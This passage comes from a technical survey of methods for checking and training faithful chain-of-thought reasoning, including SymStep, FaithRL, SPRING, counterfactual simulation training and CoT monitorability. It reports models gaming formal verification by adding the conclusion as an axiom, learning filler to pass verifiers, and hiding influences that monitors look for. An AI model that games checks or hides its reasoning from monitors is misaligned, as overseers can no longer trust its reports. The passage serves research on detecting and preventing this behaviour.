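*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks each step against a table of possibilities. It is mainly meant for grid puzzles, such as working out which of three people owns which pet and lives in which coloured house. The model makes one claim at a time, for example that Bob's house is blue. A program called a constraint propagator then crosses out blue for Alice and Carol. If the model next claims that Carol's house is green, only red remains for Alice, and the program fills it in. If a claim conflicts with the table, the model receives an explanation and tries again.

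SymStep's check is weaker than LogicGuide's because it tests whether a claim is consistent with what came before, not whether it follows. If the model began by claiming that Alice owns the fish, when in the solution she owns the cat, the program as described would accept the claim because nothing has yet ruled it out. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the program can accept a fabricated claim if it fits the earlier ones.

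A second version, SymStep+G, also gives hints. After each accepted claim, it names the unsolved cell with the fewest remaining options and lists them. With Claude Haiku, it solved 34 of 35 puzzles from ZebraLogicBench (97%), while SymStep without hints solved 28. The full benchmark has 1,000 puzzles with up to six houses, but Usmanova and colleagues sampled only puzzles with two or three houses and excluded those with more than one solution or with clues that their software couldn't read.

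Haiku solved none of the 35 puzzles when it answered directly or with an ordinary chain of thought. That is suspiciously low, because a puzzle with two houses and three attributes has only eight possible solutions, and random guessing would solve one in eight. On another puzzle set, Usmanova and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet's baseline scores of 0% to a parser that could not handle its longer answers, but they report no such fault for Haiku. SymStep takes its answers from the table, so a faulty parser of final answers could lower only the baseline scores.

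The hints also seem to matter more than the checks. On six puzzles, each run three times, the model found a correct solution every time with hints alone and 72% of the time with checks alone. It made no contradictory claims in the runs with hints, so there were no errors for the checks to catch. In a published transcript, one hint lists "Cat" as the only option for Alice's pet before the model has made any claim about pets, although all three pets should still be possible under the paper's rules. The transcript is abridged and may omit a step, but if the hints used information from the clues, the model did not do all of the reasoning itself.

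### Letting a solver compute the answer

In an example of ordinary chain of thought from Usmanova and colleagues, the model works out that Adam is the engineer and Chris is the teacher, then swaps their jobs in its final answer. LogicGuide could not prevent this error, because the model writes the final answer itself. SymStep prevents it by taking the answer from the table.

Faithful CoT, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, has a solver compute the answer. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the method translates the question into a formal language, such as Python or the planning language PDDL, then processes the result to solve the problem. For the triangle with legs of 5 and 12, the model could write a program that computes the hypotenuse and adds the three sides. Running it would give 30. If the program instead set the hypotenuse to 16,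 running it would give 33, so the earlier chain, which stated 16 but used 13, could not occur.

In the notation used earlier, a deterministic solver S running a program z replaces π(a | x, c) with

a = S(z),

so the prompt can affect the answer only through the program.

*Logic-LM* (2023) uses a similar design and describes its reasoning as faithful provided that the problem formulation is correct. That condition is needed for the answer to be correct, but not for the answer to depend causally on the program, because a wrong program also determines its answer. The guarantee covers only the steps up to the solver's output, which Logic-LM may use a language model to translate back into English.

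A program doesn't have to contain any reasoning either. For the metals question, a model could write a program that compares four melting points or one that simply returns B. The answer depends on the program in both cases, but only the first program gives a reader any reason for it.

### Matching the formalization to the question

LogicGuide guarantees that each formal inference follows from the formalized assumptions, and executing a program guarantees that the answer comes from that program. Both guarantees hold by construction if the software works correctly. As with VeriCoT, the formalization may not match the question. LogicGuide checks only the syntax of axioms, so it would even accept the desired conclusion as an axiom.

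*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested how often models exploit this gap. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 reasoning problems into Lean and tried to prove or refute the conclusions. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, the paper found no systematic gaming, even with prompts designed to encourage it. They usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

In a second setup, the models had to translate first and then prove the conclusion without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. The paper analysed 105 of these, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the translation, but it made its errors in the first stage, so comparing the stages cannot find them.

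One problem required linking a win at a place to a win at an event held there. GPT-5 treated the two as different, could not prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom, but still answered "Uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise about the place as if it were about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion, and answered "True". It had written in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Lean accepted the proof, and would have accepted it whatever the model's reason for choosing that reading.

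## Turning a verifier's verdict into a training reward

A verifier that can reject bad chains can also supply a training reward that makes passing chains more probable. The trained model can then be deployed without the verifier. Under ideal conditions, training on the verdict produces almost the same distribution of chains as filtering with it. Real training departs from these conditions in several ways, and even under ideal conditions, training does not favor faithful chains over other chains that pass.

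### Filtering and training in the ideal case

Let y be a chain together with its answer, let V(y) be 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if not, and let p be the pass rate of the original policy π.

Filtering, also called rejection sampling, means drawing chains from π until one passes. The chain that the user receives then has the distribution

π(y | x) · V(y) / p,

which is the original policy restricted to accepted chains. Each draw passes with probability p, so the method needs 1/p draws on average, or four if the pass rate is 25%.

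Reinforcement learning looks for a new policy π′ that earns a high reward without moving too far from π. A common objective is

E[V(y)] − β · KL(π′ ‖ π),

where the average is over chains from π′. The KL divergence is the average of log(π′(y | x) / π(y | x)) over the same chains. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how much a given divergence costs.

To find the best π′, define

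π\*(y | x) = π(y | x) · exp(V(y)/β) / Z, with Z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β).

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π′ ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π′, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π′ equals π\*. The optimal policy is therefore the original one with the probability of every accepted chain multiplied by exp(1/β), then renormalized. Its pass rate is p · exp(1/β) / Z.

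| β | Pass rate at the optimum, starting from 25% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% |

As β approaches zero, the probability of rejected chains also approaches zero, and π\* approaches the filtered distribution. At β = 0.5, the model writes an acceptable chain in one draw 71% of the time. Raising that rate further would increase the divergence penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always passed would have a divergence of log 4, about 1.39, and a score of 1 − 0.5 × 1.39 = 0.31, whereas the optimal policy scores 0.48.

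Developers can also filter the trained model's output. At β = 0.5, getting an accepted chain takes 1.4 draws on average instead of four. The accepted chains have the same distribution as before training, because training multiplied all of their probabilities by the same factor. If a chain that mentions the professor was half as likely as an equally valid one that doesn't, it is still half as likely after training.

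### What breaks the equivalence

Training algorithms work from small samples and usually stop well short of the optimum. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used one, samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the verdict is yes-or-no and 25% of responses pass, every response in a group of eight fails about 10% of the time, and the group provides no signal. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens 92% of the time. Filtering would eventually find a rare good chain, but GRPO can only reinforce the chains it samples during training.

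Users also send prompts that were not in the training set. A filter checks every new chain, whereas a trained model can apply only what it learned from other prompts. It may learn little that carries over, since fine-tuning on VeriCoT's verified chains hardly changed how often a small model's own chains passed. Even a model with a 71% pass rate fails in the other 29% of cases, and no verifier flags those failures.

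The verifier's errors can also matter more in training than in filtering. Suppose the verifier checks only whether steps are supported, and 5% of a model's chains are filler that restates the prompt and always passes. The other 95% are real attempts at the problem, and about 21% of them pass, so the overall pass rate is 25%. After filtering, one in five accepted chains is filler.

Ideally, training would keep that proportion. But the model can learn to write filler much more easily than it can learn which real attempts will succeed. If it can only change how often it uses filler, the best policy at β = 0.1 is to write filler 99% of the time. The pass rate would then exceed 99%, and the training curve would look like a success.

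### How a validity filter can hide more cues

Suppose a cue has influenced 100 chains. Sixty are valid and mention the cue, 25 are valid but don't mention it, and 15 are invalid but mention it. A verifier accepts every valid chain and rejects 90% of the invalid ones.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, mentions the cue | 60 | 60 |
| Valid, silent about the cue | 25 | 25 |
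| Invalid, mentions the cue | 15 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | 86.5 |
| Silent share | 25% | 28.9% |

The share of valid chains has risen from 85% to 98%, but a reader is now more likely to receive a chain that hides the cue. Training on the same verdict has a similar effect. At the optimum for β = 0.5, 28.3% of chains hide the cue.

Whether the filter raises or lowers the silent share depends on which chains are invalid. If five or more of the 15 invalid chains were silent, the filter would lower it. There is some reason to expect the filter to raise it instead, because openly deferring to a cue is often a bad argument. "The professor thinks the answer is B, so it is B" is an honest account of a deferential model's reasoning, but the conclusion doesn't follow without the premise that the professor is right. The gallium chain, which doesn't mention the professor, passes easily.

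### Two methods called FaithRL

Two groups published methods named FaithRL in 2026. Both reward steps that the supplied documents support, so what they call faithfulness is groundedness.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Some questions are unanswerable because a needed document is missing, and the correct response to these is "I don't know". The outcome reward depends on the model's rates of correct responses (x₀) and wrong answers (y₀) before training. It is +y₀ for a correct response, 0 for declining an answerable question, and −x₀ for a wrong answer.

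Qwen2.5-7B initially got 59.2% of one test set right and 16.3% wrong. With those rates, a guess raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right exceeds 78%, or 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163). A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else would make any guess worthwhile.

A verifier then checks whether each step relies only on the evidence that the question requires. If a response did better than its group's average, training reinforces only the supported steps. If it did worse, training penalizes only the unsupported ones. The model is therefore not penalized for supported steps in a chain that ends in a wrong answer, or rewarded for unsupported steps in one that ends in a right answer.

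During training, the share of supported steps in Qwen2.5-7B's chains rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while it barely changed under GRPO that rewarded only answers. This increase mostly shows that the optimization worked, because the method optimizes for supported steps and the chains were on training questions. On mathematics problems from outside the training data, where a language model compared each sentence with a reference solution, the gain was 6.5 points.

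Gui and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. The results are averages for Qwen2.5-7B over three sets of questions. The remaining responses are unnecessary refusals.

| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| With the new outcome reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| With step-level credit | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| With both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

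Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the outcome reward, which doesn't depend on the chain. Step-level credit alone lowered correctness by five points. Combining the two recovered almost all of that loss and produced the fewest wrong answers. The method adds less than 15% to the cost of training, but it needs datasets that list the evidence for every question, which few real tasks have.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithRL, in which a learned verifier compares each sentence of the chain with the whole source document. If the final answer is wrong, every part of the chain receives −1. If it is right, each supported sentence receives +1 and each unsupported one −1. FaithRL also cuts a chain just before its first unsupported sentence and lets the model continue from there. Comparing the old and new endings shows which continuation from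 the same starting point led to a better result.

With the sentence rewards, models learned to write the kind of filler described above, sentences that were correct but added nothing. Nie and colleagues responded by penalizing supported sentences that closely resemble earlier ones. The first repetition reduces the sentence's reward by 0.2, and each further repetition reduces it by another 0.2, so the reward is zero by the fifth.

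The table shows averages over five question-answering datasets for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Training | Answers supported by the document | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without the penalty for similar sentences | 77.9% | 61.1 |
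| FaithRL without cutting and resampling | 67.2% | 54.3 |

Without resampling, support for answers falls back almost to where it started, so the sentence rewards alone barely improve it. The share of unsupported sentences in the chains also fell, from 21.0% to 7.5% on news questions that the model answered correctly. This is better evidence than the training verifier's score would be, because a different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the sentences.

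With the answer-only reward, the model's answers on the same news dataset became better supported, but its chains became less supported. The reward reinforces everything in a response that ends correctly, including the invented parts. To test whether these inventions matter, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the unsupported statements in chains that had ended correctly. The small model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. The researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time, which raised the rate, but the result shows that a false statement in a chain can reflect a misreading that would cause errors in other answers.

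Neither reward is designed to make a model disclose what influenced it. If the professor's opinion is not part of the evidence, a sentence admitting that the model relied on it counts as unsupported. When the response is correct, Gui and colleagues' method would not reinforce that sentence, and Nie and colleagues' method would penalize it. A model could improve its score under either method by leaving out the admission.

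### SPRING rewards new deductions

A solver can replace the learned verifier if the model writes its steps in a formal language. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles with a method called SPRING. The model translates the clues into formulas, then alternates between English explanations and formal deductions before giving its solution. During training, the Z3 solver classifies each deduction.

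Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol live in three different houses, one red, one blue and one green. The clues are that Bob's house is blue and Carol's isn't red.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carol's house is green | Valid and new | It follows from the clues and the rule that each house has a different colour |
| Alice's house isn't green | Valid but not new | It already follows from the previous step and the same rule |
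| Alice's house is red | Valid and new | The earlier steps alone would still allow blue |
| Bob's house is blue | Valid but not new | It repeats a clue |
| Alice's house is blue | Contradictory | It conflicts with the clues |

The novelty test is meant to exclude filler, but some can still pass. The test compares a step with the earlier steps, and rejects it for repeating a clue only if the two are logically equivalent. If the model had opened with "Bob's house isn't red", a weaker version of the first clue, that step would have counted as new.

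SPRING's reward starts with

0.15 · parsed + 0.10 · format + 0.60 · accuracy.

If the translated clues are consistent and lead to a single answer, it adds

(0.5 + 0.5 · accuracy) · (0.40 · novelty + 0.30 · consistency − 0.15 · contradiction).

Consistency here means that the deductions and the final solution can all be true together.

Ali and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 to about 14 billion parameters on 250 puzzles from ZebraLogic and tested them on 700 others. The table gives the share of puzzles they solved completely. The answer-only column shows the score from the better of two prompts.

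| Model | Answer-only reward | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

Without the novelty term, three of the four models did worse with the solver's feedback than with a reward for answers alone. The rest of the process reward penalizes contradictions and favours consistency, and a model can satisfy both without getting closer to a solution. The chains fit that explanation. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed a puzzle, it wrote 49 steps on average without the novelty reward and nine with it, and the novelty reward also cut contradictions from 6.8 to 0.5 per 100 steps. On law-school admission questions, the full method beat the answer-only reward by 5 to 11 points.

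SPRING also shows how far real training stays from the theoretical optimum. With its β of 0.01, the optimum would raise a response's probability relative to one scoring 0.1 lower by a factor of about 22,000. Almost all of the probability would go to the best-scoring responses, yet the trained models still failed 22% to 46% of the test puzzles.

The solver checks the deductions against clues that the model itself translated, so a mistranslation can earn a reward. If every component of the reward runs from 0 to 1, a model that mistranslates a clue, reasons perfectly from the mistranslation and gets the wrong solution can earn 0.60, compared with 1.55 for a flawless response. The accuracy terms make this a poor strategy when the model can solve the puzzle, but when it can't, valid reasoning from the wrong clues still earns more than invalid reasoning.

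### Agreement without better reasoning

SPRING's consistency term rewards agreement between the chain and the answer. Developers can also reward this agreement without a solver. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They call a response faithful if the conclusion in the chain matches the final answer, and note that this is a weaker test than showing what caused the answer.

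Qwen2.5-VL-7B was first trained with a reward for correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses whose chain was correct and matched the answer generally fell during training. The model might write that an object faces left and then correctly answer that it faces right. The reward did not depend on whether the chain was right, so the model had no incentive to correct it.

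Zhao and colleagues then added text to 40% of the training questions, hoping that the model would learn to check such text against the image. The additions were split equally between correct captions, misleading captions, correct openings to the chain and misleading openings. The model became better at resisting misleading captions, but its chains still grew less consistent with its answers.

The next reward gave credit only if the answer was correct and the chain agreed with it, which helped preserve agreement. But when this reward was combined with the added text, training collapsed onto shortcuts such as following correct captions and correct openings. A model that copies a correct caption gets the full reward without looking at the image, because its answer is right and its chain matches. After a misleading opening, the model gets the reward only if it notices the error, corrects it in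 the chain and then answers correctly. If it seldom manages this, most of its reward comes from cases where the added text is correct, and training reinforces what it did there.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that such a reward works only if the base model can already tell good text from bad. Their results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets, so the collapse is evidence that training can fail this way, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

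### A verdict that stayed inside the model

Training can also apply the verdict to a model's internal representations instead of its text. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) tests this with models that write an explanation followed by a short claim that a program can check. A small classifier predicts the program's verdict from the model's activations, averaged over the explanation. Training adds the classifier's error to the usual next-token prediction loss, which pushes the model to encode the verdict while it processes the explanation.

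In one test, the models explained pieces of code and made claims about properties such as running time. The classifier recovered the correct values 98.6% of the time with the added loss and 28.6% without it. The written explanations were less accurate. In those that Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed, the stated running time was right in about 18% of cases, while guessing among the three options would give 33%. Given selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list, a model correctly tagged the running time as growing with the square of the list's length, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list in a single pass.

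Increasing the weight on the classifier's error by a factor of up to 10,000 did not improve the explanations. In these runs, the classifier was perfect after one pass through the data, so its error was close to zero and gave the model almost no training signal. A more fundamental problem is that the added loss scores activations and doesn't compare possible explanations. A model can satisfy it by storing the right label in its activations while writing about a different algorithm.

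The result might have been less stark with different training data. Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately paired the code with mismatched explanations, so the ordinary loss trained the models to write wrong explanations. The models were also small; the largest was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The experiment still shows that a verdict can be easy to read from a model's activations while the model's text contradicts it, so a classifier that finds the verdict there does not prove that the explanation is honest.

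The stored information could affect the claim in a simpler synthetic task. Replacing the explanation's activations in the first layer changed the claim in 73% to 89% of cases after training with the added loss, and in 31% without it. But the added loss gave no control over the explanation's wording, so Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest reinforcement learning with a verifier's reward, which scores what the model actually writes.

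### Keeping graders away from the chain

Penalizing a model's stated reasoning can make its chain of thought less informative, because the model may learn to leave a thought out while still acting on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a chain may contain information that training rewards the model for keeping out of its output, such as an intent to misbehave. Developers could lose that information if they penalize the chain as well.

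On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published recommendations for training frontier models, which The Indian Express summarized in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. Graders should still penalize models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, so they have to detect exploits from what the model does. The recommendations cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

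Developers can break such a rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen chains of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not made the chains less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

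A chain hidden from graders can still become less informative, because rewards for answers and actions also change how a model reasons, as the vision-language experiments showed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for frontier models did not appear to make chains meaningfully harder to monitor. It measured how well a monitor could predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception, not whether a chain matched its answer. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

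A developer who keeps graders away from the chain can't use SPRING or either version of FaithRL, because they all compute rewards from the chain's steps. Rewards from a simulator that reads the chain are ruled out for the same reason. The developer could instead ask the model to include a formal derivation in its answer and reward the derivation. A solver could check it as strictly as before, but a monitor looking for the professor's influence would still need to read the ungraded chain.

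## Counterfactual simulation training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) describe a method, CST, that rewards a model for simulatable chains of thought. A second model, the simulator, reads a finished chain and predicts how the first model would answer a changed version of the prompt. A chain is simulatable if it leads the simulator to the correct prediction, and Hase and Potts call such chains faithful.

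Grading chains of thought can reward a model for hiding what influenced its answer. CST discourages this because a chain that leaves out the professor's influence misleads the simulator and scores poorly. It does not penalize the model for following the professor.

### One question, five steps

Hase and Potts use only questions with two options, so any change of answer moves either towards the cue or away from it. Suppose the metals question offers only tin and gallium, and the model answers tin to the plain question but gallium when the prompt includes the professor's opinion.

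1. The researchers make a pair of prompts. The original prompt x includes the professor's opinion, and the counterfactual prompt x′ is the same question without it.
2. They run the model on both. For x it writes the gallium chain c and the answer a, gallium. For x′ its answer a′ is tin.
3. The simulator g reads x, c and a, then predicts the answer to x′. The gallium chain only compares melting points, so the simulator predicts gallium again and the chain scores 0.
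4. A copy of the model from before training rewrites the failed chain, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. Its instructions are to begin with reasoning that strongly supports tin, then to state that it is changing its answer because of the professor.
5. Training makes the rewritten chain more probable and the original one less probable. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds.

The score in step 3 is

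F = 1 if g(x, c, a, x′) = a′, and 0 otherwise.

Step 4 can make a chain less valid. The rewritten chain has to argue for tin, which has the higher melting point, and then defer to authority, so VeriCoT would probably reject it.

For a good chain c⁺ and a bad chain c⁻, with their answers a⁺ and a⁻, the loss is

L = −R · log π(c⁺, a⁺ | x) − λ · R · log(1 − π(c⁻, a⁻ | x) + ε).

The loss falls as the good chain becomes more probable and the bad one less so. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, which gives the bad chain less influence, but they saw little difference between values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. If the formula is applied to whole chains, as written, the bad chain contributes almost nothing. Any particular chain of a hundred words has a probability near zero, so the term is close to the logarithm of 1, which is zero. The term matters more if the software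 applies it token by token.

The weight R is 5 for chains that changed whether the simulator's prediction was right. To find them, the simulator makes a second prediction from the answer alone. A chain is actively helpful if only the prediction made with the chain is right, and actively harmful if only the prediction made without it is right.

Giving extra weight to actively helpful chains trains the model to follow cues as well as to admit following them. Without the chain, the simulator rarely predicts that a cue changed the answer, so most actively helpful chains are ones in which the model followed a cue and admitted it. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models. They report that a higher weight can increase cue-following and that a lower one can reduce it while still improving the monitor.

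### False admissions and the G-mean

A model could also learn to credit the professor in every chain, which would make the statement useless to a monitor. CST's score discourages this. Suppose the model would have answered gallium anyway, but writes that it is only deferring to the professor. The simulator then wrongly predicts that the model would answer tin to the question without the cue, so the chain scores 0. The instructions for rewriting such chains are to say that the cue had no influence.

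Hase and Potts therefore measure monitoring in a way that counts both kinds of error. Recall is the share of influenced chains that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced chains that it clears. The G-mean combines them:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity).

Suppose a cue has influenced 200 of 1,000 chains.

| Monitor | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
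| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Flags 128 influenced and 152 uninfluenced chains | 64% | 81% | 77.6% | 72% |

The monitor that flags nothing has the highest accuracy but is useless. Its G-mean is zero, as is that of any monitor that misclassifies every case in one of the two groups.

### Results with cues

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. Their six training cues included a tick beside one option, a fabricated answer key and endorsements from named professors. They used six other cues only in testing, including a claim that the model had given the same answer before, a plea from a user whose job depended on the answer, and a tip from an ouija board. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer 35% of the time and the test-only cues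 16% of the time. Most experiments used 1,000 training questions, 2,000 test questions and five random seeds.

For gpt-oss-120b, CST raised the G-mean by about 35 points on MMLU, which the paper's abstract describes as a gain in accuracy. The G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets covering logical entailment, two kinds of ethical judgement and law. On the entailment questions, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the monitor wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of uninfluenced chains. A monitor given only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the chains.

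The effect also carried over to questions unlike those in training. Hase and Potts trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions and tested it on three other sets:

| Test questions | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| ARC (school science) | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| ETHICS (everyday moral questions) | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 24.7% | 71.8% |

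Prompting a model to reason faithfully helped much less than training it to. The best of four prompts for Qwen3-235B described the test, including the simulator and the changed question. It raised the G-mean by about 11 points, compared with about 36 for CST. More general prompts, such as an instruction to include everything that mattered to the answer, did worse. For gpt-oss-120b, Hase and Potts instead raised the reasoning-effort setting, which barely changed the G-mean.

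Before training, larger models' chains of thought were no more accurate about what had influenced their answers. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both started at a G-mean of 35% on held-out cues, and training raised them to 61% and 70%. But Qwen3-235B did not clearly beat Qwen3-30B, whose chain of thought mentioned real influences more often but also mentioned more influences that were absent. The evidence that size helps therefore comes mostly from the smallest model's weaker result. CST usually changed the models' accuracy on the questions by no more than one or two points.

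### Changed questions without a cue

CST can also use counterfactual questions that a language model writes. The language model might change a question to ask for the least of something instead of the most, or replace a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator could not succeed just by solving the question.

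One original question asked whether "The man is hiking" follows from a description of a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground. Before CST, gpt-oss-120b answered no, saying that the man might be on a street. The changed question put him on a mountain trail, so the simulator predicted that the model would answer yes, but it still answered no. After training, the model explained in its chain of thought that the man could just be standing there, and the simulator correctly predicted that it would answer no to the changed question.

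Such improvements were rare enough that the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The chain's advantage over the answer alone grew on two of the four datasets, from 1.5 to 2.4 points on entailment and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On the other two, predictions made without the chain improved too, so the model's answers became more predictable without its explanations becoming more informative. MMLU showed no gain.

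Another experiment suggests a reason. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original prompt to the changed one, so the model had to describe how it would react to a cue it had not seen. It ended up guessing which cue to discuss, and a chain about a marked answer does not help the simulator if the changed prompt quotes a professor instead. A model writing a chain about a hiker faces a similar difficulty, because almost any detail of the scene could change.

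### Rewriting chains or waiting for good ones

CST can run without step 4 by sampling several chains per question and reinforcing those from which the simulator predicts correctly. Hase and Potts compared this form of reinforcement learning, using eight chains per question, to rewriting from a single chain. They tested both methods on gpt-oss-120b with cues on MMLU.

| | Rewriting | RL alone |
|---|---|---|
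| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | over 10 hours |
| G-mean on held-out cues | 81% | about 67% |
| Average chain length after training (137 words before) | 133 words | 187 words |

RL can reinforce an admission only if the model writes one, whereas the rewriter supplies one for nearly every failed chain. The comparison even favoured RL, because the simulator reasoned before predicting, which helped RL but made little difference to rewriting. The growth in chain length suggests that longer chains were more likely to mention the cue by chance, and that RL reinforced length along with the mention.

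Rewriting is less reliable for questions without a cue, where it succeeded at most 70% to 80% of the time. For these questions, Hase and Potts combine rewriting with 16 sampled chains of thought per question.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

CST made little difference for dissuading cues, which argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on ordinary cues, but only from 53% to 57% on dissuading ones. This is surprising because the model trained on the same four dissuading cues used in the test and fitted the training examples perfectly, yet it generalized poorly to new questions. With two options, marking A as wrong is logically the same as marking B as right, so the difficulty must lie in how the model handles the wording. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

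The score also depends on the simulator. A capable simulator may infer an influence from a vague chain of thought, while a weaker one may need an explicit statement. The main experiments used the same simulator for training and as the test monitor, so some of the gain may reflect wording that suits that simulator. With RL alone, the choice of simulator mattered a great deal, and most of the ones Hase and Potts tried gave very weak results.

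A model trained with CST may still follow a misleading cue whose influence it discloses. In one physics question, a comment in the prompt marked the wrong option as correct. After CST, gpt-oss-120b worked out that doubling the Sun's mass would double its pull on Mars, wrote that the marked option "seems wrong physically", and chose it anyway. A monitor can catch this by reading the chain of thought, but the training doesn't help a user who sees only the answer.

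A correct prediction also does not show how the model reached its answer. The cue may have fixed the answer directly, or it may only have led the model to recall gallium's melting point. The model answers tin to the plain question in both cases, so a chain that argues for tin and then defers to the professor scores 1 in both, although it is false in the second. The rewriting instructions make this the standard explanation for every influenced answer.

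### Verbalization fine-tuning

Deployed models often go through further reinforcement learning, which may stop them disclosing what influenced their answers. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this with a deliberately flawed reward. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to disclose the influence of two cues. For each training example, Claude Sonnet 4 minimally edited a chain of thought that the model had written without the cue, so that it ended in the answer the cue suggested and gave the cue as the reason. They call this training verbalization fine-tuning (VFT).

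Reinforcement learning came next. In 90% of its examples, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and the model earned its reward by giving that answer. Turpin and colleagues measured the share of all responses that followed a cue silently:

(1 − verbalization rate) × cue influence rate.

The table compares VFT to both no preparation and consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore cues by training it on reasoning it produced without them. The figures are averages over cues that neither method used.

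| Preparation | Admits the cue: before RL | Admits the cue: after RL | Follows the cue silently: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Before RL, consistency training looked like the better method, with only 2.5% of responses following a cue without admitting it, compared with 6% after VFT and 9% with neither method. RL then taught all three models to follow the cues at least 99% of the time. This worked directly against consistency training but not against VFT, because a model can earn the same reward while admitting that it is following a cue.

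The rate rose from 43% to 94% even though the reward depended only on the answer. This is likely because chains that openly adopted the cue led more reliably to the rewarded answer, so RL reinforced the admission along with the answer. VFT is compatible with a rule against grading the chain during RL, because it trains the chain only before RL begins. The evidence comes from one small model and from cues that always identified the rewarded answer, which is a more conspicuous flaw than rewards for real tasks usually have.

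In Hase and Potts's own comparison of the two methods on gpt-oss-120b, CST raised the G-mean by 27 points and VFT by 5. CST had higher recall and fewer false alarms. The test favored CST somewhat, because CST trains against the simulator's predictions and the G-mean measures those same predictions, while VFT uses a judge that checks whether the chain mentions the cue and relies on it. The comparison also covers only the fine-tuning methods themselves, and most of VFT's benefit in the original experiments appeared during the later RL. The result supports CST as a way to train disclosure directly, but doesn't show which method would hold up better under a flawed reward.

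### REMUL: listeners that carry on the reasoning

A listener can also test a chain by continuing it. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes REMUL, a method in which a speaker model writes a chain and an answer. The method cuts the chain after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each truncated chain, with the question, to three listener models, which finish the reasoning without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker earns one point each time a listener reaches the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct, up to nine points per chain.

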